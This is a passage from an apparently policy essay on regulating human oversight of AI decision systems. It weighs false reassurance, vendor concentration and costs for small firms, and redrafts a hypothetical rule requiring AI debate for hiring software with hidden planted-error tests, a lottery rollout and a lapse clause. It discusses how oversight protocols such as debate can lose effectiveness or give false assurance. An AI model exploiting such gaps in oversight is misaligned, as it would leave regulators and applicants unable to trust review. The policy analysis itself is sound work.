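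| The rule gives false reassurance | Reviewers approve planted errors, or companies cut other safeguards |
| A few vendors supply everyone | The same mistake appears at many companies at once |
| The burden falls on small firms | Small providers leave the market, or pay far more per decision than large ones |

A technique can go out of date quickly. When Elasky and colleagues used a stronger judge, debate lost most of its advantage over consultancy, and a provider could make that upgrade in an afternoon. If nobody repeated the test, the law would keep requiring two debaters after most of the benefit had disappeared.

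Compliance that exists only on paper is easier to detect than false reassurance, because a regulator can send a second team to inspect what the first team approved, as New York's Comptroller did. Article 50 could create false reassurance if people start to assume that unmarked photographs are genuine, since a forger can remove the marks or use a system whose developer ignores the law. To check whether a human oversight rule has the same effect, the regulator could plant errors in reviewers' files and compare companies' spending on other controls before and after the rule.

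Dependence on a few vendors can develop even when a rule names no product. IPTC argues that only one specification, C2PA, fits the code's wording on signed metadata. AI Audits USA, citing an academic study that it doesn't name, says three firms produced more than half of New York's published audit reports. A common supplier of oversight is riskier than a common metadata format, which is useful because everyone's software can read it, since one blind spot in the supplier's product would affect every customer. Incident reports should therefore name the vendor of the oversight software as well as the vendor of the system that failed.

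The burden on small firms comes mostly from fixed costs. If building and testing an architecture costs €100,000 a year, a provider whose software handles a million decisions a year pays €0.10 per decision, while one handling a thousand pays €100. The EU's relief for smaller companies includes simpler documentation and tailored penalty caps. Simplifying their paperwork makes sense, but accepting a worse result is harder to defend, because an applicant suffers the same harm whatever the company's size. A shared testing service would cut the cost without lowering the requirement.

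### Drafting a rule that can be withdrawn

If a regulator wanted to pursue the hypothetical debate proposal, it could redraft it for hiring software as follows.

| Drafting step | Original proposal | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Named outcome | None | Recruiters correct more of the software's wrong rejections without overturning more of the right ones |
| Baseline measurement | None | Six months of hidden tests before anyone changes anything |
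| Staged start | Every provider at once | 60 providers, of which a lottery picks 30 to start |
| Independent evaluation | None | An evaluator whom the authority chooses, with published results |
| Review clause | None | The rule lapses after three years unless the evaluation finds a gain |

The redraft covers only rejections before an interview, which avoids disputes over which decisions count as consequential. The evaluator invents applicants and hides their files among real ones. The software recommends rejecting every invented applicant, but half of these recommendations are wrong, for instance because it overlooked a qualification that the job advertisement asks for. The evaluator includes correct rejections because a recruiter who overturned every rejection would correct all the wrong ones. These obvious, checkable mistakes can't represent every bad hiring decision, so the evaluator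 also compares rejection rates for different groups of real applicants.

The duty can't rest on providers alone, because the recruiters work for the employers. The redraft would require employers to give recruiters a minimum time per file, and it would require model developers to meet a minimum score on a discrimination test.

To measure the baseline, all 60 providers would find customers willing to run the hidden tests on their recruiters' existing routine. Each provider's tests would include 100 files of each of the two kinds, which would add 20 hours of reading at six minutes a file. Without a baseline, the regulator, like New York, couldn't tell afterwards whether anything had improved.

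The lottery preserves a comparison group, but it treats companies unequally for a while, so the law should expressly permit it. The number of providers matters more than the number of files, because recruiters who use the same software tend to make similar mistakes. If the correlation between results from the same provider is 0.02, 100 files of one kind from each of 30 providers are equivalent to about 1,000 independent files after the earlier correction for correlated decisions. That is enough to detect a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of wrong rejections that are corrected. Ten providers could never supply the equivalent of more than 500 independent files, however many they tested. The 30 providers that start would also run a single critique on a separate set of test files, for the comparison that the EU's necessity test requires.

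The authority would choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on all providers, so that no provider could pick a lenient one. The evaluator would publish its success thresholds before collecting any data, as researchers did in the British trial of AI breast screening. It would repeat the tests whenever a provider replaced a major model, and put every result in a public register that nobody could overwrite.

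A review clause can keep a rule in force unless somebody changes it, as with the AI Office's marking code, which the Office must reassess every two years. A lapse clause ends the rule unless somebody acts to keep it, which suits an expensive architecture with weak evidence. Suppose the debate rule continues only if the 95% confidence interval for the gain in corrected rejections lies entirely above zero, and recruiters overturn no more of the right rejections than before. A useless rule would then survive at most about 2.5% of the time, well below the 9% break-even chance in the earlier repeal calculation.

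Some useful rules would lapse too. On the corrected rejections alone, a rule with a true gain of five points would continue about 84% of the time, but one with a true gain of two points would lapse about 80% of the time. If a gain of two points would justify the burden, the regulator needs many more providers in the trial. A lapse clause also gives companies a reason to delay the evaluation until the rule expires. The redraft could therefore allow a single one-year extension if the results were late, with penalties for providers who withheld data.

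The duties to log decisions and report serious mistakes would continue after the debate rule lapsed. Providers could choose to keep using debate, and the regulator could use the logs to check whether recruiters made more mistakes at the companies that stopped.
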